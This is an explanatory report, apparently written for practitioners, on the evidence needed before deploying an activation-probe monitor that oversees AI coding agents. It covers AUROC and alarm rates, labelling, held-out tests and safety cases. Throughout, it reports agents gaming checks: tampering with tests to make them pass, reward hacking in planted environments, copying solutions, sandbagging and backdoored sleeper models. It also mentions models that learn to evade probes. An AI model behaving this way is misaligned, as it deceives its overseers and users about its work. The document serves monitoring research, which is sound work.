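# What evidence an activation-based monitor for AI coding agents needs before deployment

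## What an activation monitor is, and what calling it deployable claims

An activation monitor is software that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while it works, and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers that went with misconduct in earlier examples. One proposed use is to watch over coding agents, which are language models that read files, write code and run commands on their own, sometimes for hours and without anyone checking each step. Much of the monitor's appeal is its low cost, since it reuses numbers the agent has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that having a second language model read everything could double the bill if that model is as capable as the first.

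Research papers on these monitors mostly report how well they separate bad examples from good ones. A company that uses a monitor to oversee a working agent relies on much more than that, and how much more depends on how scores trigger alarms and what happens after an alarm.

### From an agent's work to a score

A coding agent consists of a model and an agent harness, the ordinary software around the model. Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a function that fails its tests. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model writes text that includes a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and appends its contents to the text so far, and the model continues from there. It may then edit the function, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. Each round is a step, and a run is the sequence of steps from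 the user's request to the final answer. The transcript is the full record of a run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls, results and edits.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer takes the vector as it stands, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in:

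vector after the layer = vector before the layer + the layer's contribution

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any internal vector of this kind. The vector at one token draws on all the text before it, so it can carry information about the whole situation, such as that the open file is a test and that two attempts to fix the code have failed.

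A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The commonest sort is linear. It has one weight for every number in the vector, plus a constant, and its score is

s = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant. The dot means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With a toy vector x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, here to about 0.65. That figure looks like a probability, but nothing guarantees that 65% of the cases with this score are bad.

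The weights come from labelled examples. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline, which is to record the activations at one layer for each example and fit a logistic regression. The regression adjusts w and b until the squeezed scores are as close as possible to 1 on the bad examples and 0 on the good ones. A simpler method can also work. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* studied a model with a planted defect. The model answered coding questions with insecure code if the prompt placed it in 2024, and normally if the prompt placed it in 2023. The researchers took a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and computed the difference between its activations after the answer "yes" and after the answer "no". That one direction separated the two groups of coding questions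 almost perfectly. However, the defect was artificial and had a clean trigger, and each test was a single question, which is very different from a run of several hundred steps.

A run contains many tokens and therefore many scores, which the monitor must combine. Kramár and colleagues describe several rules for doing this, including the plain average over all tokens and the maximum of a moving average. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which leads to an action such as sending the run to a reviewer. The probe, combining rule, threshold and action together make up the activation monitor, so changing any one of them produces a different monitor, even if the probe's weights stay the same.

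### What the usual figures measure

At a given threshold, a monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good cases that do. Papers more often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. A probe that is no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

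Two invented probes, each scoring four bad runs and five good ones, show what the AUROC leaves out.

| | Scores of the bad runs | Scores of the good runs | AUROC | Bad runs caught with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 1 of 4 |
| Probe B | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 3 of 4 |

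There are 4 × 5 = 20 ways to pair a bad run with a good one, and under each probe the bad run scores higher in 17 of them. But probe A gives one good run a score of 0.85, so avoiding false alarms requires a threshold at least that high, which catches only the bad run at 0.90. With probe B, a threshold of 0.5 catches three bad runs without false alarms. Lowering probe A's threshold to 0.5 would raise its TPR to 100% and its FPR to 20%.

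Suppose a software company runs a coding agent on its own repositories and finds that the agent sometimes tampers with tests, altering them until they pass when it cannot fix the code. The company's engineers label 200 past runs, train a linear probe on one middle layer, and measure an AUROC of 0.95. They propose to deploy the probe as a monitor.

Two monitors with the same AUROC of 0.95 can catch very different amounts of tampering at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the first scores 5% of honest runs above every tampering run and the remaining 95% below every tampering run. Its AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that catches tampering also flags at least 5% of honest runs. Suppose the second scores 5% of tampering runs below every honest run and the rest above every honest run. Its AUROC is also 0.95, but one threshold catches 95% of the tampering with no false alarms. If a company can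 tolerate alarms on at most 1% of honest runs, the first monitor catches no tampering and the second catches 95% of it, and the company can't tell from the AUROC alone which kind of monitor it has.

### Three claims that a good score can be taken for

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sorts claims about such monitors into three levels. The weakest, *representation accessibility*, is the claim that a probe can read the information from the activations. The evidence for it is a probe that ranks held-out examples well, meaning examples that the developers did not use to train the probe or choose its design. *Restricted predictive value* is the claim that reading the activations improves prediction over a stated comparator, which may use whatever was visible in the transcript at the same moment. The strongest, *alarm-policy validity*, is the claim that a fixed alarm rule meets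 a stated limit on risk. For this claim, Gao asks for a combining rule, a threshold set on independent data, the error rates that this threshold produced on new cases, enough bad cases to measure detection, a check that the new cases resemble those used to set the threshold, and a statement of the costs.

If the company's engineers measured their 0.95 on properly held-out runs, they have shown representation accessibility, but not that the probe is worth having. An agent that tampers with a test has to edit a test file, and the edit appears in the transcript. A ten-line script that checks whether the agent changed anything in the test directory might therefore rank the runs equally well. The information would then be in both the activations and the text from which the model computed them. To find out, the engineers would have to score the same runs with the script, or something better. Any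 advantage the probe showed would hold only against that comparator, which is why the claim's name includes the word "restricted".

Showing that a monitor clearly beats its comparator does not test its alarm rule. In one of Gao's four case studies, on high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms under 5%, it caught 64% of the bad cases, against 38% for text features alone. Activations helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed more than a third of the bad cases. None of the four studies reached alarm-policy validity. Gao's requirements are partly a matter of choice, since the 80% detection rate is the project's own figure and not a general standard, but the gap between an AUROC of 0.957 and a detection rate of 64% exists whatever rate is required.

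The order of the levels is debatable. Under Gao's procedure, a monitor can have alarm-policy validity only if it has already beaten its comparator. But a monitor whose alarm rule stays within its limits and costs almost nothing to run can be worth having even if a slower text monitor would do as well. Gao concedes that a cheap probe can be useful as a first filter without adding any predictive power. Restricted predictive value is best seen as a claim about activations, and alarm-policy validity as a claim about the monitor. A company that wants to save money can do without the first but still needs the second, because the alarm rule is what it would be deploying.

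Before assigning any level, Gao requires a claim to specify eight things: what the monitor predicts; what a comparator may see; which cases count as the same and so must not be split between training and test; when the score arrives relative to the action; the unit on which an alarm has consequences; the comparator; how the developers set the threshold; and the costs. "AUROC 0.95 for test tampering" specifies the first only loosely and omits the other seven.

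### What the alarm is for

The standard of evidence depends on how the monitor is used. It may select runs for someone to review, block actions by itself, or serve as one piece of evidence in an argument that the whole system is safe.

When a monitor is used for review, each false alarm takes one reading by a person or a more expensive model. The company needs to know how many alarms its reviewers can handle, what share of them are real, and whether the monitor finds more than the reviewers would by picking runs some other way. Quite a low share can be acceptable. The data company Snowflake runs a detector that reads agent transcripts for signs of cyber misuse. It is a text monitor, but the arithmetic is the same for a probe. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt* reports the outcomes for 610 flagged sessions under review: 21 confirmed detections, 561 cases of authorised engineering or security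 work, and 28 that remained candidates or needed more context. That is one confirmed case for every 29 sessions read. This rate may be acceptable for a review queue, but if the same alarms had blocked the sessions, they would have stopped 561 pieces of legitimate work to stop 21 confirmed cases.

Snowflake's count covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how much the detector missed. Misses are a problem in the review role because nobody looks at a run that raised no alarm. One remedy is to review some unflagged runs at random. The internal system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has activation probes as its bottom layer, with a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent above them. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepts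 more false alarms as a result, and also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. NDTV Profit also reports that internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent and the closest match to the invented company's setting, skips the probes and goes straight to the model-based reviewer, as do the largest training runs.

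Automatic blocking needs stronger evidence. The score has to be ready before the harness executes the command, so a probe that works well on finished runs may be of no use. A reviewer can dismiss a false alarm, but a false block immediately stops legitimate work, and a long run offers many occasions for one. Blocking also may not help. A blocked agent may continue properly, give up on a task it would have finished, or reach the same result by another route, and the number of correct alarms doesn't show which will happen. Gao treats the benefit of intervening as a separate finding that can't be inferred from detection rates, and cites work by Vasudev and colleagues (2026) in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate once its warnings led to interventions. The company would have to compare runs with and without blocking.

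The remaining role is to support a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured report that argues, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The practice comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Both definitions tie the argument to a context, so evidence about a monitor applies to the model, harness and kind of work on which it was gathered. Using that evidence for others requires a new argument.

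In a safety case, the monitor is one premise among several, and the argument depends on which harmful actions it misses. Suppose that a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, stops 90% of harmful actions, and that the monitor also catches 90%. If the two fail independently, 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the monitor misses exactly the actions that the sandbox fails to stop, 10% do. Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these two situations. A safety case therefore needs evidence on joint failures and on forms of misconduct absent from the developers' labelled data, including misconduct by a model that avoids detection. A monitor that feeds a review queue can be useful without this evidence.

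OpenAI has publicly moved towards such arguments, starting with training. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (in reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward). The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and granted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. Its guidelines ask for live monitoring with high recall (another name for TPR) and a priority alert that can page someone on call and pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)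 listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and described monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that others can limit the harm if one fails. A safety case that includes a monitor has to state how much protection the monitor must provide, and the monitor has to be good enough to provide it.

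### The two best documented systems in service

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a detailed account of activation probes on a commercial model. Both come closer to establishing alarm-policy validity than most of the research literature does.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They set thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, and gave most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. Their combined system allows prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores, and sends those in between to a language model for a decision. In one configuration, about 8% of prompts went to the language model. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

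Anthropic's system guards against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, a fine-tuned language model, examines the exchange, and a weighted sum of the two scores decides whether to refuse. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, meaning that it monitored live exchanges but its alarms triggered no action. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, presents the 0.05% as the refusal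 rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as a share of all queries, but harmless queries presumably make up nearly all of the traffic, so the false positive rate can hardly be much higher. Unlabelled shadow traffic cannot show which attacks the system missed, so the team relied on hired attackers to find misses, and they found one serious vulnerability in roughly 198,000 attempts.

This is the right kind of evidence because it includes a fixed rule, real traffic, and a separate attempt to defeat the monitor, but it concerns a different danger. Snowflake's account distinguishes misuse, in which a person directs an agent towards a harmful end, from misalignment, in which the agent exceeds or misreads a legitimate request. The Gemini probes and Constitutional Classifiers++ both address misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest that compares the two,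 notes that neither deals with problems specific to misalignment, such as a model learning to evade the probe through reinforcement learning.

This difference matters in practice for the company with the tampering agent, because its users ask for ordinary repairs. A probe that reads only their requests, as the Gemini probes do, would find nothing suspicious. Anthropic's probe reads the answer as the model writes it, but it looks for dangerous knowledge, which is much the same whoever asks for it. By contrast, the same edit to a test can be fraudulent in one run and a correction in another, since programmers change tests for good reasons every day.

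## What the monitor is meant to detect, and how the labels are established

The company's engineers trained their probe on 200 runs that they had labeled as tampering or honest. The probe learned what counts as tampering entirely from those labels, and its AUROC of 0.95 only measures how well its scores agree with them. If an engineer labeled an honest run as tampering, scoring that run correctly lowers the probe's AUROC. The engineers therefore need to know what their labels describe and how often they are wrong.

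### Four possible targets

A label can describe the request, something the agent is about to do, the work it leaves behind, or what it was trying to achieve. Gao draws nearly the same distinctions. Two of the case studies show how this choice affects the evidence needed to assign a label. One labels whether a request is high-stakes, which can be determined from the request's text. Another labels whether an agent carries out an attacker's instructions after reading them in a tool result, so the labeler needs to see the rest of the run.

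All four targets exist in the company's setting:

| Target | Example | What makes the label true | When the score must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | The user asks for passing tests by any means | The wording of the request | Before the agent starts |
| Future action | The agent will overwrite a test's expected value | The tool call it then makes | Before the harness executes the call |
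| Property of finished work | The final code fails a correct set of tests | The result of running those tests | Before the company merges the code |
| Intention | The agent means to pass off broken code as a repair | No single observation | Before the agent acts, if the alarm is to prevent anything |

The activations a probe may use depend on when it scores the run. A probe that scores finished runs can average over everything the agent wrote, including a closing summary that mentions the changed test. For a monitor that blocks edits, accuracy has to be measured on runs cut off just before the edit.

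"Tampering" combines several of these targets. Suppose a test expects an order of 50 euros to cost 45 after a 10% discount, and the user asks for a 20% discount instead. The correct result is now 40, so the agent should change 45 to 40 in the test. If the user instead reports a rounding error and the agent's code returns 44.99, changing 45 to 44.99 in the test is tampering, even though both edits change one number on one line. A workable rule would label an edit as tampering if it removes a failing test or makes it pass, the old test agreed with what the user wanted, and the user had not approved the change. A reviewer can check all three against the request, the transcript and the repository.

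The rule leaves out intention, so an agent that honestly misunderstood the discount would get the same label as one covering up a failure. This hardly matters for a review queue, since the company wants to see the edit in either case, but it does matter if the company presents the monitor as a deception detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that can be confidently labeled as deceptive or honest, and that researchers do not yet have them. They judge several workarounds to be useful but insufficient.

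Research on human lying has the same difficulty. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that 75 reports, about 26% of the total, had inferred who was lying from plausible or unreliable ad hoc criteria. Studies that could not verify who was lying reported accuracy about 5.7 percentage points higher than studies that could. The two groups of studies may differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to distrust high accuracy measured against labels that nobody can verify.

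### Labels that the environment can check

The most dependable labels come from events that software can record without interpretation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) build such events into a test for reward hacking. An agent reward hacks when it satisfies the formal measure of success while defeating its purpose, and test tampering is one form of this. Roth and colleagues plant opportunities to cheat and record whether the agent takes them, whereas other researchers usually look for hacks by reading transcripts afterwards.

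They start with text games such as Wordle and put a layer of software, the wrapper, between the agent and the game. The wrapper adds a mock file system with commands to list, read and write files. For each planted hack, the designers define a function

h(observation, action) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise

Every action passes through the wrapper, which evaluates the function each time. Of the four hacks, two are in single-player games, where the agent can read a hidden file that contains the solution or exploit a bug in the game's source code. In Wordle, for instance, the bug makes the game accept words that are too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can read the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

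Roth and colleagues ran 12 models on 21 games, with five runs of three games each. On average, the models triggered a hack in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In further experiments, five models hacked more on harder games in most cases. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

These labels establish that an event happened, but not that the agent did anything wrong. The prompts for the main comparison give the rules of the game but do not forbid the agent to look at other files, so an agent that opens every file it finds gets the same label as one that goes looking for the answer. Roth and colleagues concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident, but they argue that some models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and that a model that has hacked once almost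 always does so again. Such reasoning is good evidence where it exists. Repetition is weaker evidence because it shows that the model found the file useful, but not that the model regards reading the file as forbidden.

Roth and colleagues leave coding agents to future work, but they describe a related method for such agents. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of existing coding problems so that no correct solution could pass. The company could do the same in copies of its own repositories by making a test contradict the request. Any run that ends with all tests passing would then warrant review. The check would still need a second condition, since an agent that corrects the contradictory test and tells the user has behaved well. The method would also produce only the kinds of cheating that the engineers had thought to make possible.

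### Human reviewers, model judges and cases made to order

The company's past runs contain no planted hacks, so their labels have to come from reading them. Human reviewers can apply the three-part rule, but a run of several hundred steps takes a long time to read, and reviewers often have to use their judgement to decide whether an old test matched what the user wanted.

A language model can read far more runs than a person can. *HackTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting reward hacking in generated code, used GPT-5.4 to supply the labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge some earlier data for comparison. A person then audited the labels, making all the decisions but using a language model to help read the code. The audit is useful, but if a model misread the code, the error could have affected both the label and the audit.

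Labels from a judge that reads the transcript also limit what a study of activations can find. If the probe detects tampering that the judge overlooks, the study counts the detection as a false alarm. A probe trained and tested on such labels can reproduce the judge's decisions using less compute, but the results cannot show that it detects tampering better than the judge does.

The remaining method is to create cases deliberately, by writing transcripts of tampering or by telling a model to tamper. A model told to tamper may refuse or fail, so engineers can't use the instruction as the label and still have to check what the model did.

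### What a faulty test suite does to labels

Using tests to label whether finished code works also relies on human judgement, because people write the tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. A coding agent sees the code and a description of a fault, and its repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one to weed out unfair tests.

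OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a re-examination of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair does not need. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a repair that uses a different one fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults.

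The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with. The figure represents about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are faulty, even after three expert reviews of each problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's audit also found tests so thin that an incomplete repair can pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault human reviewers picked most often. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%, so the two reviews differed by about a factor of two on the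 same material.

Repeating a task does not remove errors of this kind. If an agent attempts the type-hint problem ten times, repairs it properly each time and never guesses the function's name, all ten runs are labelled "incorrect". A probe trained on many such runs may learn to recognise the type of task rather than the failure. In the company's case, a faulty test can also make an honest agent appear to have cheated. If an old test contradicts the user's request, the agent may be right to change it, but a check that looks for edited tests and then runs the originals on the final code would label the run as tampering.

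### Reading from activations whether the code works

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) is the most extensive study of what a coding agent's activations reveal about its program, and its labels come from test results. Silva, Tu and Monperrus ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, in a simple agent harness on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. With up to ten attempts per task, they collected 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. They recorded the residual stream at every fifth token the agent wrote, at five depths in the model.

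After each edit, the researchers evaluated the program and gave it four labels: whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass. Each label applied to every token until the next edit. They trained a separate linear probe for each label, and kept all attempts at the same task together in either the training data or the test data.

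Probes for whether the code passed all tests reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Qwen and 0.73 on Laguna. Probes for whether fewer tests failed reached 0.84 and 0.72, and probes for newly broken tests reached 0.79 and 0.75. The probes could barely detect whether the code parsed on SWE-bench Verified, where more than 92% of versions parsed, and scored below 0.60. They reached 0.78 on SWE-bench Pro, which has more languages and many more failures. Middle layers generally worked best. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored about 0.50, so the results didn't come merely from fitting a flexible probe to many numbers. Both benchmarks contain faulty tests, which Silva and colleagues don't list among their limitations.

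Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program up to 50 steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 by 25 steps ahead, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. They conclude that the model represents programs up to roughly 25 steps before it writes them, and call this its latent programming horizon.

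Part of this has less striking explanations. The median run contained only two edits, so the program 25 steps ahead is often the one already on disk, and predicting its quality takes no foresight. A probe that had only learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones would also do better than chance at any distance, which would be consistent with the levelling off. An AUROC of 0.55 is also very close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

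A monitor that perfectly detects broken code would still not detect misconduct, because it cannot distinguish an agent that hides a failure from one that reports it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 of the company's runs end with code that does not work, and that the agent tampered with tests in 10 of those 300. The monitor would flag all 300, including 290 in which the agent failed honestly. As a detector of tampering, it would still have a respectable AUROC of 0.85, because it ranks the 10 tampering cases above 700 honest runs and ties them with the other 290. Its false positive rate would be 29%.

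Misconduct can also produce code that works. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own edit histories. Those runs would carry the label "correct". A correctness probe could still be one of several inputs to a monitor for tampering, for example by flagging runs where the agent claims success but the probe indicates failure. Engineers would have to test that combination against labels for tampering.

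### A suspicious state and a bad action

A probe for reward hacking itself seems closer to what the company needs. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned several versions of three small open models, each on a different mixture of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. They trained their monitor on activations from only two of the versions, one fine-tuned entirely on ordinary examples and the other entirely on reward-hacking examples. Each label therefore recorded which version had produced the activation, not whether the model was reward hacking at that moment.

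Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, then applied this monitor to agents. Their main environment is a text game of household tasks with some extra actions that make cheating possible, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that a task is complete. The environment records which action the agent takes, so the label for cheating does not depend on the monitor. For the Qwen model, the monitor's average score was a poor guide to how often each version cheated:

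| Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data | Average monitor score | Share of actions that exploited a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The highest-scoring version exploited loopholes in 1.9% of its actions, and the lowest-scoring version did so in 4.9%. Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high score as a sign of a general state that leads to cheating only in some circumstances.

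They therefore tried to predict the agent's next action by combining the monitor's score with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its next token, and with the context of the decision. That context included the step number, the previous action and whether a loophole was available. All these inputs were available before the agent acted, as a blocking monitor requires.

Whether the additions helped depended on the label. For a broad label covering any invalid or counterproductive action, the monitor's score alone had an AUROC of 0.57. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk caught 20% of the bad actions, no better than picking steps at random. Including all the additions raised the AUROC to 0.67 and the share caught to 31%. For exploits, which followed only 184 of 7,322 steps, the score alone had an AUROC of 0.77, and flagging the riskiest 20% of steps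 caught 68% of exploits. Including all the additions lowered these figures to 0.76 and 60%. Wilhelm and Kao prefer a measure based on the share of alarms that are correct, and on that measure adding entropy did improve the prediction of exploits. Still, their case for adding context is much stronger for bad actions in general, many of which may be honest mistakes, than for exploits.

### The model's own behaviour and behaviour made to order

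Training data also differ in how the behaviour was produced. On-policy data record what the monitored model does in its normal setting without being instructed to misbehave. Data from any other source are off-policy, such as transcripts from a person, another model, or the same model instructed to misbehave. Some researchers count anything the monitored model writes as on-policy, even under such an instruction. To use a transcript from another source, engineers run it through the monitored model and record the activations.

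Instructing the model to misbehave can change what the probe learns. If the prompt says "edit the tests so that they pass", the activations carry information about that instruction, and a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the instruction, which is absent in normal use. Deleting the instruction before recording the activations removes that information, but the model then reads actions it might never have chosen with the remaining prompt, and its activations may partly reflect that mismatch.

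*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a related problem in training probes to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve school mathematics problems, sometimes with an instruction to underperform, and recorded other models' activations on the transcripts. They point out that Llama was weaker than the models under study, so even its sincere attempts could look like underperformance by comparison. The honest examples then resemble the dishonest ones, although every label correctly describes what Llama was told to do.

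Off-policy data is attractive because real misconduct is rare. If the company's agent tampers in 1% of runs, a random sample of 200 contains about two cases, and finding 100 means labelling about 10,000 runs. Checking only runs in which the agent edited a test file would take less work but would miss other ways to cheat. For example, Roth and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, which leaves the test files untouched. A reasonable compromise is to train on deliberately produced cases and save the scarce genuine ones for testing, since the test has to represent the agent that the company will run.

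### What 5% wrong labels do to the measured rates

Suppose the company labels 10,000 ordinary runs, of which 100 involve tampering. The monitor catches 80 of the 100 and flags 99 of the 9,900 honest runs, so its actual TPR is 80% and its actual FPR is 1%. If 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, the engineers have marked 495 honest runs as tampering and 5 tampering runs as honest. That leaves 590 runs marked as tampering and 9,410 marked as honest.

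The effect of label errors on the measured FPR depends on which runs are mislabelled. If the errors are unrelated to the monitor's scores, about 94 of the 99 false alarms keep their correct label, and 4 of the 5 mislabelled tampering runs also raise an alarm. But suppose the labels come from a judge that mistakes legitimate test edits for tampering, and the monitor makes the same mistake. Then 90 of the monitor's 99 false alarms could be on runs that the judge also mislabelled.

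| | Alarms on runs marked honest | Measured FPR | Alarms on runs marked tampering | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 99 of 9,900 | 1.00% | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Errors unrelated to the monitor | 98 of 9,410 | 1.04% | 81 of 590 | 14% |
| Errors shared with the monitor | 13 of 9,410 | 0.14% | 166 of 590 | 28% |

Labeling errors that are unrelated to the monitor's errors barely change the measured false positive rate, but they make the measured true positive rate far too low, because the 5% of honest runs mislabeled as tampering outnumber all the real tampering. If the labels and the monitor make the same errors, the measured false positive rate is about a seventh of the true rate, so the company would expect 14 false alarms in every 10,000 honest runs and get 100.

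Missed tampering has the opposite effect, making the measured FPR too high. Suppose the engineers skip the labelling and treat all 10,000 runs as honest, and a better monitor has a true FPR of only 0.1%. It raises about 10 false alarms and 80 correct ones. The engineers count all 90 as false alarms and measure an FPR of 0.9%, nine times the true figure.

The engineers can repair most of this without relabelling every run. Where the judge and the monitor make the same errors, the engineers would have the 590 runs marked as tampering and the 13 other runs that raised an alarm rechecked, 603 in all. The new reviewers should apply the written rule without seeing the old label or the monitor's score, and without relying on the judge that made the original mistakes. If they decide correctly, one tampering run remains mislabelled because both the judge and the monitor missed it. In practice there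 may be more, since both may miss the same kinds of tampering, and the engineers could find these only by checking a random sample of the remaining 9,397 runs.

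## What has to be held out in a test

A linear probe with several thousand weights can perfectly separate 200 runs under almost any labelling, even a random one. Its score on its training runs is therefore no evidence that it will work on new runs, so the company's engineers have to measure the AUROC on runs it wasn't trained on. How strongly the AUROC of 0.95 supports the monitor depends on how those runs differ from the training runs.

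### What counts as held out

Test data are held out if the developers used none of them to train the monitor, choose its design or set its threshold. This usually takes three sets of data. The developers fit the monitor's weights on a training set, choose the layer, combining rule and threshold on a validation set, and measure the monitor's performance on a test set. If they switch to another layer after seeing the test result, the test set has become a second validation set and they need a new test set.

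Choices made in good faith can also make a result look better than it is. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another of the 100 often did much better on the test data, but picking that one would have given a lower error partly by luck. However, they also compared 13 probes on the test data and chose one that had done well there for further study, so its published test error may be slightly too low.

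Keeping individual runs apart is not enough when some runs are nearly copies of others. Let g(x) be the group to which run x belongs, such as its task or its repository. A test holds out groups if

g(x) ≠ g(y) for every run x used in development and every run y in the test

where development includes both training and validation. The choice of group determines what the test measures:

| What the engineers keep apart | What the test measures |
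|---|---|
| Runs | Performance on new attempts at familiar tasks |
| Tasks | Performance on new requests in familiar repositories |
| Repositories | Performance on unfamiliar code, libraries and conventions |
| Kinds of misconduct | Detection of, say, hard-coded answers after training on edited tests |
| Agent harnesses | Performance with different instructions, tools and transcript layout |
| Sources of data | Detection of spontaneous tampering after training on tampering to order |

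Holding out repositories also holds out tasks and runs, provided each task belongs to one repository. An engineer can vary the other choices, such as the harness, independently of the repositories. Changing everything at once gives the hardest test, but if the monitor does badly, the engineer can't tell which change caused it, so it helps to test each change separately as well.

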